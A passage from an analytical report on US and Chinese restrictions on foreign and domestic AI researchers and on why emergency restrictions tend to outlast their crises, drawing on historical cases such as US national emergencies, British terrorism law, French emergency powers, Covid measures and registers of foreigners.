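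Vetting would depend on how much damage a person's access could do. For most employees, the company would check immigration status and government watch lists. For people who query unreleased models or run weapons and hacking tests, it would review contacts with certain countries, including regular travel, business interests, and continuing ties to those countries' agents or citizens. The few people able to move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something close to a government security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks. The arms rules would still bar some Chinese nationals from work meant to draw weapons information out of a model, but they could use the models for everything else.

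The two writers also respond to Lyons. They suggest that government agencies could keep the sensitive intelligence and give the company only a recommendation about access, or that Congress could override the California procedures for a defined set of sensitive jobs.

Their main argument against a ban is that it would drive researchers to China or other competitors, since American AI companies depend heavily on people from abroad. A better argument may be that the damage a person can do depends on what they can access. Keeping foreign programmers away from a finished model does little to stop a disgruntled American who has a copy of the weights, whereas checks that get stricter with greater access could apply to both.

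The test of contacts is the weak point, because a Chinese engineer who visits her parents every year and calls them every week would count as traveling regularly to China and staying in contact with Chinese citizens. Unless reviewers discount family ties, the test will exclude many people for being Chinese, even though it appears to be based on conduct. An employee who loses access on a secret recommendation also can't correct a mistake in it. Decades of practice show that companies can run control plans and still employ foreigners, but Khawam and Schnabel give no figures on how often the plans have stopped a leak.

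### How China's travel controls reached private companies

China's travel controls began with people who worked for the state. For years, Beijing has restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies, which commonly hold their senior managers' passports. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times, describes these restrictions.

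Restrictions on private AI staff were much lighter at first. Some engineers had to tell the authorities about trips abroad but did not necessarily need permission. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but had not forbidden it. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* dates the advice to March 2025 and lists the reported concerns as data leaks, technology theft and staff poaching.

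Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore. The Chinese authorities opened an investigation into the loss of technology and talent. During the investigation, they barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, the Financial Times reported. Beijing eventually ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. Of all the Chinese measures, the exit ban looks most like an emergency restriction, because it was a response to one deal and applied to two people.

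In May 2026, Bloomberg reported a broader new rule requiring founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. Officials were choosing people by their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer. Bloomberg's sources did not know how many people the rule covered or whether it included junior staff. They said it was not necessarily connected with Manus, though a main purpose was to prevent technology leaks. The industry ministry did not respond to a request for comment.

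The controls have since widened to include relatives. In late September, Bloomberg reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, and that Beijing planned to add more people over time. The report, carried by the Business Times as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), added that families of the scientists and state executives under the older controls had faced similar limits, so the government was extending a state-sector practice to private companies.

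### The Chinese exit regulation of September 2026

A published regulation, separate from the travel approvals, took effect in the same month, on 15 September. Premier Li Qiang signed it as a decree of the State Council, China's cabinet, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central departments may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the person has broken rules on export control or technology transfer in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security.

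The *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), which Sinocism published in translation with the Chinese text, states no time limit for the technology ban. The same article sets a three-year limit on bans for passport fraud and for crimes abroad that harm national security. The department must normally tell the person in writing of the facts, the reasons and the ways to challenge the decision, but it need not do so if notice could affect national security, so an engineer could first learn of the ban at the airport.

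As written, though, the regulation is narrower than the practice Bloomberg describes. Song and Guan (2026), writing for a Chinese law firm, read it as requiring a violation, so officials could not use it against people merely because of their occupation or employer. They also say it creates no general system of exit approvals, and that an employer's internal permission for a trip is legally separate from an exit ban enforced by border officers. If they are right, the approvals for AI experts and their families must rest on another, undisclosed legal authority or on informal pressure.

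The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore, who called the grounds for the curbs vague and easily adjusted. He said only actual cases would show outsiders how officials use the rules. Timewell (2026), a company blog, had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the technology clause by 6 November.

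### Controlling what people learn and controlling where they go

The American and Chinese governments both try to stop people from taking knowledge abroad. The American rule restricts foreigners' access to the knowledge, while the Chinese controls restrict travel by people who already have it. A foreign engineer in California who loses access to a model can still resign and fly home immediately. An engineer at DeepSeek can work on anything the company has, but may need permission to take a family holiday abroad.

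| Measure | Standing | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US deemed-export rule | Published regulation | In force, with no end date |
| US licence requirement for two Anthropic models | Legal order, by letter | Withdrawn on 30 June 2026 |
| US ban on foreign staff using frontier models | Reported proposal | Left out of the June executive order |
| US help with vetting | Presidential directive, voluntary for companies | Partnerships due by early October, with no duty to publish them |
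| Chinese advice against visiting the United States | Reported practice | No reported withdrawal |
| Chinese exit ban on two Manus co-founders | Reported case | No reported end |
| Chinese approvals for AI experts and some relatives | Reported practice | Wider in September than in May |
| Chinese exit ban for technology violations | Published regulation | In force, with no fixed term for a ban |

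The United States and China also differ in how a person can get free of the restrictions. In the United States, a green card ends them, and moving to less sensitive work may avoid them. Bloomberg's account suggests that a Chinese expert could not end them by changing employers, because officials look at the individual's importance. An expert who does better work may therefore become harder to release.

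The two systems may also strengthen each other. Bloomberg noted that the Chinese approvals could push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers, presumably before officials consider them important. Many would want to work for American companies, where the deemed-export rule would apply to them. The controls on relatives also show that Beijing is prepared to restrict an expert's family. This gives American officials a new reason to suspect Chinese researchers, and even those with clean records can do little to allay that suspicion.

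In the 18 months from March 2025, every reported change in China's treatment of private-sector AI staff tightened the restrictions on them. Some restrictions may also have been eased without being reported. Officials have to notify the people a new restriction covers, and some of those people talk to journalists. If officials start approving every trip, or stop asking about trips, nobody has a reason to contact a journalist.

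## Why might a restriction outlast the emergency that produced it?

China's travel controls on AI staff tightened with every reported change over 18 months, while American controls on two Anthropic models ended after 18 days. A good explanation of why restrictions last should also explain why some don't. Most existing explanations come from studies of wars, depressions and terrorist attacks. The best known is the ratchet thesis, though its critics think it describes a pattern without giving a cause.

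### Higgs's ratchet

According to the Independent Institute's summary, *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) by the economic historian Robert Higgs argues that a series of national crises wore down the traditional barriers to the growth of American government and left legacies that lasted long after each crisis. Higgs's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009) divides this process into five phases: normal times, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. During retrenchment, government gives up some of its new power but keeps the rest.

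Higgs compares a government's size after a crisis both with its size before and with what it would have been without the crisis. Suppose a government holds 100 powers and adds one a year. A crisis raises the total to 130, and five years after the start it has fallen to 108. Without the crisis it would have reached 105, so the crisis accounts for only three of the eight extra powers. Real governments are much harder to measure, because Higgs's idea of "true size" combines size, scope and power, and nobody can observe how a government would have changed without the crisis.

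In Higgs's account, some emergency agencies survive under new names or in other departments, some emergency laws stay in force, and court decisions from the crisis become precedents. One of his examples is the Supreme Court, which changed its approach to economic regulation during the Great Depression. Justice Owen Roberts, whose vote did most to bring about the change in 1937, later said it was hard to see how the court could have resisted "the popular urge". The rulings stayed in force after the economy recovered. Higgs puts most weight on how a crisis changes the public's ideas about what government should do.

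The thesis doesn't require most emergency measures to last, because the total could ratchet upward even if nine in ten ended on time. Much of the wartime expansion of American government ended with the wars, according to Econlib's *Government Growth*, but some survived, such as New York City's rent controls from the Second World War. Predicting which measures will survive requires explaining individual decisions.

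### The official who would take the blame

If an official lifts a restriction and a disaster follows, the public knows whom to blame. Keeping the restriction makes many people worse off, but they may never connect this with the official responsible.

Suppose a restriction does society 3 units of harm a year. It also cuts the yearly chance of a 1,000-unit disaster from 1.0% to 0.9%, which prevents an expected 1 unit of harm. The restriction therefore does a net 2 units of harm a year, and society should lift it.

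The official who decides faces different figures. Her share of the restriction's burden is only 0.5 units, perhaps in complaints and staff time. If she lifts the restriction, the chance of a disaster will be 1.0% a year, and she will suffer 200 units of blame if one happens. Her expected blame is therefore 2 units, which is more than 0.5, so she keeps the restriction. If the people burdened by it organise and raise her share to 2.5 units, she lifts it, although the danger is the same as before.

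In this example, the public mistakenly blames the official for every disaster that follows the lifting, although nine in ten would have happened anyway. If people blamed her only for the extra 0.1 percentage points of risk, her expected blame would be 0.2 units, and she would lift the restriction even at her original share of the cost. The same mistake discourages her from lifting a restriction that does nothing to reduce the risk, because she would still expect 2 units of blame for lifting it.

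The example also assumes that nobody blames her for a disaster that happens while the restriction is in force. If that blame would exceed about 167 units, she would do better to lift the restriction. She also has no reason to keep it once the scare has faded enough for the blame for lifting it to fall below 50 units. Blame therefore explains why restrictions are lifted late better than why they would become permanent. The numbers are invented, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

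### The number of people who must agree

Even an official who wants to end a restriction may not be able to do it alone. A US president can declare a national emergency without a vote in Congress, and under the National Emergencies Act the declaration lasts a year unless the president extends it. Since Congress amended the act after the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), majorities in both houses have not been enough to end an emergency (Weitzman 2021, *Back to Good*). Congress must pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president may therefore need the support of only about a third of one house to keep the powers, according to City Journal.

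In 2019, both houses of Congress voted to overturn the emergency that President Trump had declared to fund a border wall, even though his own party controlled the Senate (Gowder, 2019, *We Must Restrain Emergency Presidential Powers*). Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him.

What keeps a restriction in place depends on its legal form. The commerce secretary needed only a letter to withdraw the June 2026 controls on Anthropic. But a restriction that one department can end may still remain, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. Because the Commerce Department was not applying the rule's main new requirements, few companies had much reason to press for its repeal.

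### Agencies, suppliers and habit

A restriction also creates work for the officials who process applications and for the private firms that sell background checks, compliance software and legal advice. These people know the restriction better than anyone else. They would lose work if it ended, so they have good reason to argue against repeal when a legislature considers it. People who would each gain only a little from repeal have less reason to argue for it.

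Officials can also come to rely on an emergency power because it is convenient. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) describes a 1948 Israeli ordinance that let the government issue emergency regulations. The government used this power fairly sparingly, and mainly for security, until the Yom Kippur War of 1973. From 1974 it used the power almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters. A scholar cited by Gross found that officials had frequently ordered employees back to work when nothing was especially urgent or when milder means were available. The same scholar described a "narcotic effect" on officials, who could avoid the trouble of negotiating.

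### Proposals that wait for a crisis

Some emergency measures were drafted before the emergency. The political scientist John Kingdon explained how this happens in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Specialists are always drafting solutions, usually while politicians are busy with something else. An incident or a change of government can open a "policy window", a short period in which politicians care about a problem, a proposal is ready and there are enough votes to pass it. Advocates then try to get their proposal passed before the window closes.

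Higgs similarly argues that organised opponents block nearly every important proposal in normal times, until a crisis allows these proposals to pass. He describes the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 as mostly made up of provisions that the Justice Department had long wanted. Farm lobbies had likewise been seeking most of the subsidies in the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933. In a crisis, interest groups also stop blocking each other for a while, because each can get what it most wants if it lets the others do the same.

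Kingdon's account of how measures pass also has implications for how long they last. If officials wanted a power before the attack, they will probably still want it when the danger is over. A power improvised in response to the attack has fewer committed supporters, but its opponents may still need a policy window of their own to repeal it.

The June 2026 controls on Anthropic partly fit this account, because they resembled the ban on foreign employees that officials had reportedly proposed before the jailbreak came to light. But there is no public evidence that those officials also worked on the letter.

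### How emergency powers become normal

Gross, a law professor, thinks the line between emergency law and ordinary law breaks down over time. People tolerate harsh measures because they expect them to stay within limits, such as a short period, a distant place or a group of outsiders, an expectation he calls the assumption of separation. In *Misguided Response*, he treats trading noncitizens' rights for citizens' security as one example.

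His most detailed case is the right to silence in Britain. In August 1988, days after a bomb killed eight soldiers on a military bus in Northern Ireland, the British government decided to limit that right for suspects and defendants there. Ministers justified the change by pointing to terrorists, but their order applied to every criminal suspect in Northern Ireland. In 1994 Parliament passed almost the same provisions for England and Wales. Opponents fought harder this time, but many had not contested the rules when they applied only to Northern Ireland. By then the public had also been hearing about such limits for six years.

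Gross compares the process to a drug whose user needs ever larger doses. In each new crisis, the government starts from the powers it used in the last one and asks for more, which makes the earlier powers look moderate. People can also change their minds about a power once they hold it. In 1945 the British authorities in Palestine issued emergency regulations, aimed mainly at the Jewish community, and Jewish lawyers condemned them as a grave danger to freedom. Israel kept the regulations after independence. Menachem Begin, then the opposition leader, called them Nazi and immoral in 1951. His government later reformed the detention powers but argued that a state under siege could not give up special measures. In 2003 Gross reported that nearly all the regulations were still in effect.

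### The case against the ratchet

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule are the thesis's most prominent critics. Their *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) defends courts' deference to the executive in wars and other emergencies. Their opponents say that this deference does lasting damage because each emergency leaves the executive with more power than before.

Posner and Vermeule object that this argument lacks a mechanism. A ratchet has a catch that lets a wheel turn only one way. Anyone who applies the image to politics needs to identify the catch, and the usual reasons for the rise in power do not explain why it would not fall again. If Congress and the courts defer to a president because an enemy is attacking, their reason to defer should disappear when the attacks stop.

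Posner and Vermeule also think the ratchet thesis makes implausible assumptions about the people who consent to the new powers. If every emergency left the president permanently stronger, legislators would presumably notice, and next time they could refuse or attach limits. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. Posner and Vermeule think technological and demographic change explain the long-term growth of executive power more plausibly than repeated emergencies do. They add that believers in the ratchet overlook trends in the opposite direction, such as the growth of individual rights.

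According to Leonov (2017), in *Emergency Governance in Liberal Democracies*, the central claim of *Terror in the Balance* (2007) is that judges should defer to the executive in emergencies because the executive has more expertise and judges are slow, rigid and too open with sensitive information. If that is why the executive gains power, it should lose much of it in calmer times, when speed and secrecy matter less. Some powers have receded in this way. For example, President Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, did not long outlast the Civil War.

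Some measures may deserve to outlast the emergency. Posner and Vermeule (2004) argue this in *Emergencies and Political Change*, a reply to Tushnet's (2004) *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*. By their account, Tushnet worried that politicians use emergencies, and the public's errors of judgement, to pass policies they otherwise could not. They answer that emergencies also provide information and break up bad arrangements. The attacks of September 2001 showed that airline security rested on the false assumptions that hijackers would not kill themselves and could not fly the plane. A rule that corrects such an error should outlast the attack that exposed it. Posner and Vermeule also credit the Civil War with the emancipation of the slaves and the Great Depression with social security.

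Some economists raised a different objection, telling Higgs that crises were just outliers around a long-term trend, as he recalled in History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008). In a critique that Econlib (2014) quotes, Tyler Cowen pointed to Sweden, which has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy, even though it stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s.

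### How much of the thesis survives

The Swedish example is strong evidence that governments can become large without major wars, but it has little bearing on emergency restrictions, because a country can have a large welfare state and no leftover emergency laws, or the reverse. Studies of total regulation have a similar limitation. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect* found that regulatory restrictions in American states grew by 0.41% between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72% between 2020 and 2021. The pandemic was still going on in 2021, so these figures can't show whether restrictions outlasted it.

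Posner and Vermeule's demand for a mechanism is harder to meet. The blame example supplies one for a single restriction, because the official risks more by lifting it than by keeping it. Posner and Vermeule could reply that this again relies on people making mistakes, and that a rival politician could win votes by promising to end a restriction that costs three times what it saves. That reply is good when the people who bear the cost can vote or fund a campaign, but the rival has much less to gain when they are foreigners.

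Gross's evidence also shows that the idea that powers recede when an emergency ends is incomplete, because someone has to decide that it has ended. Leonov complains that Posner and Vermeule never discuss the distinction between normal times and emergencies in detail, though their argument depends on it. A war can end with a surrender or a treaty, but terrorism and AI-assisted hacking have no comparable end date.

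### Predictions

If the blame mechanism is right, restrictions on people without votes or lobbyists should last longer than restrictions that hurt organised industries. If Posner and Vermeule are right, how long a restriction lasts should depend mainly on the danger, regardless of whom it affects. A fair test would compare restrictions that respond to similar dangers and use similar legal instruments but fall on different groups. If the restrictions ended at about the same time, that would count against the blame mechanism.

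In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, Posner and Vermeule argue that democratic failure is no more likely in emergencies than in normal times, and they doubt that courts should give foreigners special protection in emergencies. Even if they are right, a restriction on noncitizens might outlast the emergency, because noncitizens can't vote in normal times either.

Some foreign AI researchers have employers who lobby for them, as the industry reportedly did against the proposed ban. Foreign doctoral students and independent researchers have no such help, so restrictions on them should last longer than restrictions on foreigners with powerful employers.

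A restriction may also meet more resistance when it spreads to people with political support. Crooked Timber (2010) suggested that the critical test of harsher rules for terrorism suspects might come when the government had to decide whether to apply them to white Christian militias. Such resistance can't be relied on, though. In the British case, limits on the right to silence met more opposition when they were proposed for England and Wales, but Parliament passed them anyway.

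Emergency powers that lie dormant and place no burden on officials should stay in law longest, because officials have no reason to risk even a little blame by repealing them. One example is the Feed and Forage Act of 1861. The US government used it in 1971 to fund the invasion of Cambodia, and the president invoked it again three days after the attacks of September 2001. Well-known examples like this are weak evidence on their own, since people tend to forget the old powers that a legislature quietly repealed. A proper test would follow every emergency power created in a given period.

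Measures drafted before a crisis should also outlast improvised ones, because they already had supporters. This will be difficult to test, since a measure that took years to draft may instead last because it is better written.

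## How long have emergency powers lasted in practice?

American presidents declared 56 national emergencies between 1979 and the end of 2015, and 34 of them lasted at least ten years. These emergencies are a fairer test of durability than most because the president has to publish every declaration, so the record includes short-lived emergencies as well as famous ones. But most of them support sanctions on foreigners, and other emergency measures have lasted for very different lengths of time. Most Covid restrictions, for example, ended within about three years.

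### National emergencies in the United States

Congress introduced yearly renewal of national emergencies in the National Emergencies Act of 1976, after its committees found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, 2024). A companion law of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency freeze foreigners' property and restrict dealings with them. Most current emergencies support sanctions under the 1977 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions*.

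The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Judging by its entries, 47 were clearly in force on that date and 38 had ended. The status of the other six, which date from 2024 and 2025, is unclear because the list shows no renewals for them. The median age of the 47 was just over 11 years, or about seven and a half if the other six are included. The oldest of the 47 dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the US embassy hostage crisis in Tehran.

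The number of US national emergencies in force has risen quickly. The Congressional Research Service counted 30 in February 2019 (Aftergood 2019, *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*). The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reported 48 in March 2026. Kommersant's *Спецрежимный президент* reports that President Trump declared another on 27 August, when he banned the purchase and installation of foreign-made electrical equipment that could expose the power grid to sabotage.

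### Counting the emergencies that ended

A median age of 11 years among emergencies still in force can overstate how long a typical emergency lasts, because long emergencies are more likely to be in force at any given time. Suppose a government imposes ten restrictions every year, and nine end after one year while the tenth lasts for 30. After a few decades, 39 restrictions will be in force at any time, and 30 of them will be long-lasting. Looking only at these 39 would suggest that about three quarters of emergency restrictions last for decades, even though nine in ten end within a year. Histories of emergency powers have the same bias because they focus on the powers that lasted.

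Counting only emergencies that have ended understates how long emergencies last. The 38 ended emergencies on the Brennan Center's list lasted a median of about three years, but that figure leaves out the Iran emergency and all others still in force. Counting only those still in force has the opposite problem. Following every emergency from its declaration avoids both errors, and those declared by the end of 2015 have all had time to reach ten years.

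| Declared | Number of emergencies | Lasted at least ten years | In force in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–2000 | 29 | 12 | 6 |
| 2001–2015 | 27 | 22 | 18 |

The later emergencies lasted longer, but the short early ones exaggerate the difference. Of the 17 early emergencies that ended within ten years, eight were stopgaps for export controls or measures against weapons proliferation, and new emergencies on the same subjects replaced several of them. Excluding these eight raises the share of early emergencies that reached ten years from 12 of 29 to 12 of 21.

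The record fits the prediction that restrictions on foreigners will outlast restrictions on people who can vote. The emergencies over Hurricane Katrina, the 2009 flu pandemic and Covid, which mainly affected people inside the United States, all ended within little more than three years. But hurricanes and pandemics also end more clearly than disputes with hostile governments, so these cases can't show whether the emergencies ended sooner because they affected voters or because the crises behind them had clearly ended.

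The emergencies have also grown in scope. Presidents at first aimed them at foreign governments, but Casey and colleagues found that they increasingly target individuals and groups, such as hackers and certain people associated with the International Criminal Court. A president can also use an old emergency for a new purpose. President Obama declared an emergency over hacking in April 2015, and President Biden amended it in 2023 as part of his order on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025 but continued the hacking emergency in March 2026. He has also kept a 2023 emergency that supports limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. He last renewed it in August 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries*, 2026).

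### Endings and renewals that change little

Of the 38 emergencies that ended, presidents revoked 32, five expired, and Congress ended one. But in at least 11 cases, the revoking order also declared or amended another emergency on a related subject. In 2019, for example, President Trump revoked a 1995 emergency over terrorists who threatened the Middle East peace process, but kept and amended the broader terrorism emergency that President Bush had declared in September 2001.

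Some emergencies also came back. President Biden ended the emergency over the International Criminal Court in April 2021, and President Trump declared a new one in February 2025. An emergency over foreign equipment in the power grid, declared in May 2020, apparently lapsed after a year without anyone deciding to end it, and the order of August 2026 revived the idea five years later. The figures above count these as short emergencies and so understate how long some of the policies lasted.

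Renewals can overstate how long emergency powers are used, because a president may renew an emergency without using the powers it provides. President Trump declared an emergency over Brazil in July 2025 and used it to impose a 40% tariff. The Supreme Court struck down the tariff in February 2026, but he renewed the emergency that July. Jovem Pan's *Casa Branca renova por mais um ano a emergência nacional* explains that the renewal imposed no new penalties and only kept the legal basis for possible later measures. In 2014, President Obama ended the main provisions of a 2003 order on Iraq but left the emergency in place, and it was still in force in 2026.

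An emergency can continue in practice even after a president misses the yearly deadline to renew it. In 2018 the president renewed a 1995 emergency over Iran two months late. The emergency had legally lapsed, but he continued it as usual.

After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush set up a sanctions programme under one of two emergencies that every president since has renewed. Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, wrote that nobody decided the programme should be permanent, but "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, which quotes her, adds that Congress is supposed to revisit emergencies every six months, but that earlier reports found no evidence of it doing so properly. The government still uses this programme heavily, so its renewals reflect use, although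 the notices look much like the one for Brazil.

### Executive orders

An executive order needs no renewal, so it can last simply because no later president revokes it. Presidents have left about three quarters of all executive orders unrevoked. Even a new president from the other party usually revokes only a small number at first. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's.

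In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) used survival analysis to study the orders that presidents issued between 1937 and 2013. This method estimates the chance that a president will revoke an order in the next period, given that it has lasted so far. It can include orders still in force without guessing when they will end, which avoids the mistake of studying only orders that have already ended. Thrower explained how long an order lasts by its fixed characteristics and by political changes after a president signs it. Presidents are more likely to revoke an order when their views are far from those of the president who issued it.

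In 1986 a single order by President Reagan revoked more than 360 old orders, nearly a quarter of all the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House called the revoked orders obsolete or inactive, so many had presumably been dormant for years. The study's main effects are weaker without Reagan's order.

The study covers executive orders of every kind, most of them unrelated to emergencies, and barely addresses whether a hastily drafted order lasts as long as a careful one. Thrower's later essay, *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, describes the effect of drafting on an order's lifespan as a subject for future research.

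### How American export controls outlived their own statute

From 2001 to 2018, the United States ran its main export control system under a national emergency. The stated cause was the expiry of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress had repeatedly failed to extend in time. Presidents responded to these lapses by declaring an emergency and using their emergency economic powers to keep the regulations in force. The Brennan Center for Justice lists six of these declarations between 1983 and 2001. The first lasted about two months and the fifth nearly seven years.

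President Bush declared the sixth export control emergency on 17 August 2001, when the Export Administration Act was about to expire again. He officially described the threat to the country as "related to the expiration" of the act. Each year after that, the president had to find that the threat continued. In the August 2018 notice, reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2018), the president still gave the reason that Congress had not renewed the act. By then, an export control emergency had been in force for about 28 of the previous 35 years.

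In the same month, Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which gave the controls a legal basis with no expiry date. The Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic under this law in June 2026.

The emergency continued after the original reason for it was gone. The new act had left in place three sections of the old one (11A, 11B and 11C), which deal with sanctions for violations such as helping other countries to build missiles or chemical weapons. The president relies on emergency powers to carry out these sections, and this became the new reason for renewal, as the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2024) shows. The emergency is now in its 26th year. The president continued it again in August 2026, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control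 Regulations* (2026).

The 1979 act expired under its sunset clause, but the controls survived because the president continued them under another law. A sunset clause may therefore do little if officials can issue the same rules under a different statute. However, hardly anyone in Congress wanted export controls to end altogether, so the case is weaker evidence about restrictions that many legislators want to end.

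### Britain's temporary terrorism law

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act eight days later. The act banned the Irish Republican Army and let ministers exclude suspected terrorists from Great Britain. The police could hold a suspect for 48 hours without charge, and for another five days if a minister agreed. The powers would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed them.

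Parliament kept renewing them and passed new versions of the act in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The 1976 version needed renewal only once a year. The 1984 version extended some of the powers to international terrorism but could last only five years, after which Parliament would have to pass a new act. The 1989 version dropped that limit.

The Labour Party voted against renewal for more than a decade while in opposition. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland that had led to the 1974 act. In 2000 Labour, now in government, replaced the temporary act with the Terrorism Act 2000, which has no expiry date and covers all kinds of terrorism. The temporary law had lasted just over 26 years when its replacement took effect in February 2001.

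Some of the powers did end or become milder. The government let the power to exclude people lapse in 1998, and the 2000 act required a judge, instead of a minister, to approve longer detention. Parliament later raised the seven-day maximum to 14 days and then, in 2006, to 28, subject to yearly renewal. A new government let the 28-day limit lapse in January 2011, so the maximum went back to 14 days. The renewal dates made it easy for a government to drop a power it no longer wanted, but they never forced a government to give up one it wanted to keep.

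### France's state of emergency

On 13 November 2015, during attacks that killed 130 people in and around Paris, the French government declared a state of emergency under a law from the Algerian war. Officials could order searches of homes without a judge's approval, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes. Within weeks, the government had put some two dozen climate activists under house arrest before a United Nations conference in Paris, though the emergency was a response to terrorism. The police carried out most of the searches in the first few months, but Parliament extended the emergency six times, and it ended on 1 November 2017.

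Just before the state of emergency ended, Parliament passed a law that put milder forms of several emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials could still search homes, restrict a suspect's movements, close places of worship and set up security zones. But a judge now had to approve each search, and a suspect could move around at least their whole municipality. Parliament set these four powers to expire at the end of 2020, extended them to July 2021, and then made them permanent.

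France's state of emergency lasted just under two years, but a weaker version of it is still in force nine years later for people whom officials suspect of links to terrorism. When Britain and France made their temporary powers permanent, they also gave judges a larger role. These two cases don't show that most emergency laws end this way, since both are well known largely because the powers became permanent.

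### Covid restrictions

In 2020 most of the world's governments closed schools and businesses and restricted travel, and many ordered people to stay at home. These measures have largely ended, which suggests that emergency restrictions do not normally become permanent. Researchers at the University of Oxford tracked the policies of more than 180 countries until the end of 2022, by which time nearly all of them had dropped compulsory stay-at-home orders. China kept its lockdowns longer than other large countries and abandoned them in December 2022. In Britain, many of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 expired after two years, as the act provided.

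In April 2023, the US Congress ended the national emergency over Covid, the only emergency on the Brennan Center for Justice's list that Congress ended. The 2009 flu emergency had already lapsed, since no president seems to have renewed or revoked it.

Officials lifted pandemic restrictions even though they risked blame for any deaths that followed, probably because the restrictions were so burdensome. Lockdowns hurt almost everyone, including voters and large companies, and cost governments a great deal in lost taxes and support payments. Vaccines and falling death rates also gave officials a public reason to stop. A restriction on a few thousand foreign specialists would create much less pressure to lift it, and officials would have no daily count to show that the danger of espionage was falling.

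A government can also lift a lockdown but keep the law that allowed it, and a tracker of restrictions would not show whether that law is still in force. The Covid record cannot show how long restrictions last when only one country has imposed them, because governments in 2020 and 2021 could watch what happened when their neighbours reopened.

In the United States, restrictions on foreigners were among the last COVID-19 restrictions to end. Most states had dropped their mask rules by the spring of 2022, but the federal government required most foreign visitors arriving by air, though not American citizens, to be vaccinated until May 2023. Title 42, a public health order that let border officers expel migrants without hearing their asylum claims, ended the same month. The federal health agency had tried to end it a year earlier, but several states sued and a federal judge stopped the agency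 from doing so.

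## What became of earlier registers of foreigners?

Britain began registering foreigners with the police as a war measure in August 1914 and stopped in August 2022. The United States registered about five million foreigners from 1940, largely stopped enforcing the requirement to register, and revived it in April 2025. A separate American register, for men from 25 mostly Muslim countries, ran from 2002 to 2011. The Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which presidents have used in wartime to register and detain foreigners, is still in force.

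Like other famous cases, these four can't show how often such measures last. None of them singled out scientists, although many scientists were subject to them.

### Britain's war measure

Parliament passed the Aliens Restriction Act in a single day on 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war on Germany. The act let the government control foreigners by order during a war or in a case of "imminent national danger or great emergency". Officials could refuse them entry, deport them, keep them out of certain areas and make them register with the police. Within about five weeks the police had registered more than 60,000 Germans and Austro-Hungarians. By late 1915 the government was holding about 32,000 men in internment camps. It also extended registration to other foreigners, including citizens of allied countries.

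The powers should have lapsed with the war. But in 1919 Parliament let the government use them for another year, even without a war or emergency. It also repealed the Aliens Act of 1905, the main peacetime law on immigration, so refusing to renew the emergency powers would have left Britain with almost no control over who entered. Parliament renewed them every year for about half a century, in bills that extended many expiring laws at once.

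The powers soon covered matters that had little to do with German spies. The 1919 act made it a crime for a foreigner to promote industrial unrest in an industry where he had not worked for at least two years. A 1920 order required foreigners in general to register with the police, and employers needed a permit to bring in a foreign worker.

The Immigration Act 1971 replaced the emergency powers with permanent ones at the start of 1973. New regulations kept police registration but applied it to fewer people. By the end, it covered citizens of about 40 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, who came for more than six months. The Home Office abolished the scheme in August 2022, when visa applications already gave it most of the same information.

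The yearly deadline did not end Britain's emergency powers because Parliament had repealed the ordinary law they replaced. Legislators who disliked the powers could not let them expire without losing controls that nearly all of them wanted. American legislators faced the same problem with export controls between 2001 and 2018.

### Five million registrations

Congress passed the Alien Registration Act in June 1940, as German armies overran France and newspapers warned of hidden enemy agents at home. Foreigners aged 14 or over who stayed for 30 days or more had to register and be fingerprinted, and parents had to register younger children. People registered at their local post office and answered questions under oath about their arrival, work, memberships and arrests. Nearly five million had registered by early 1941.

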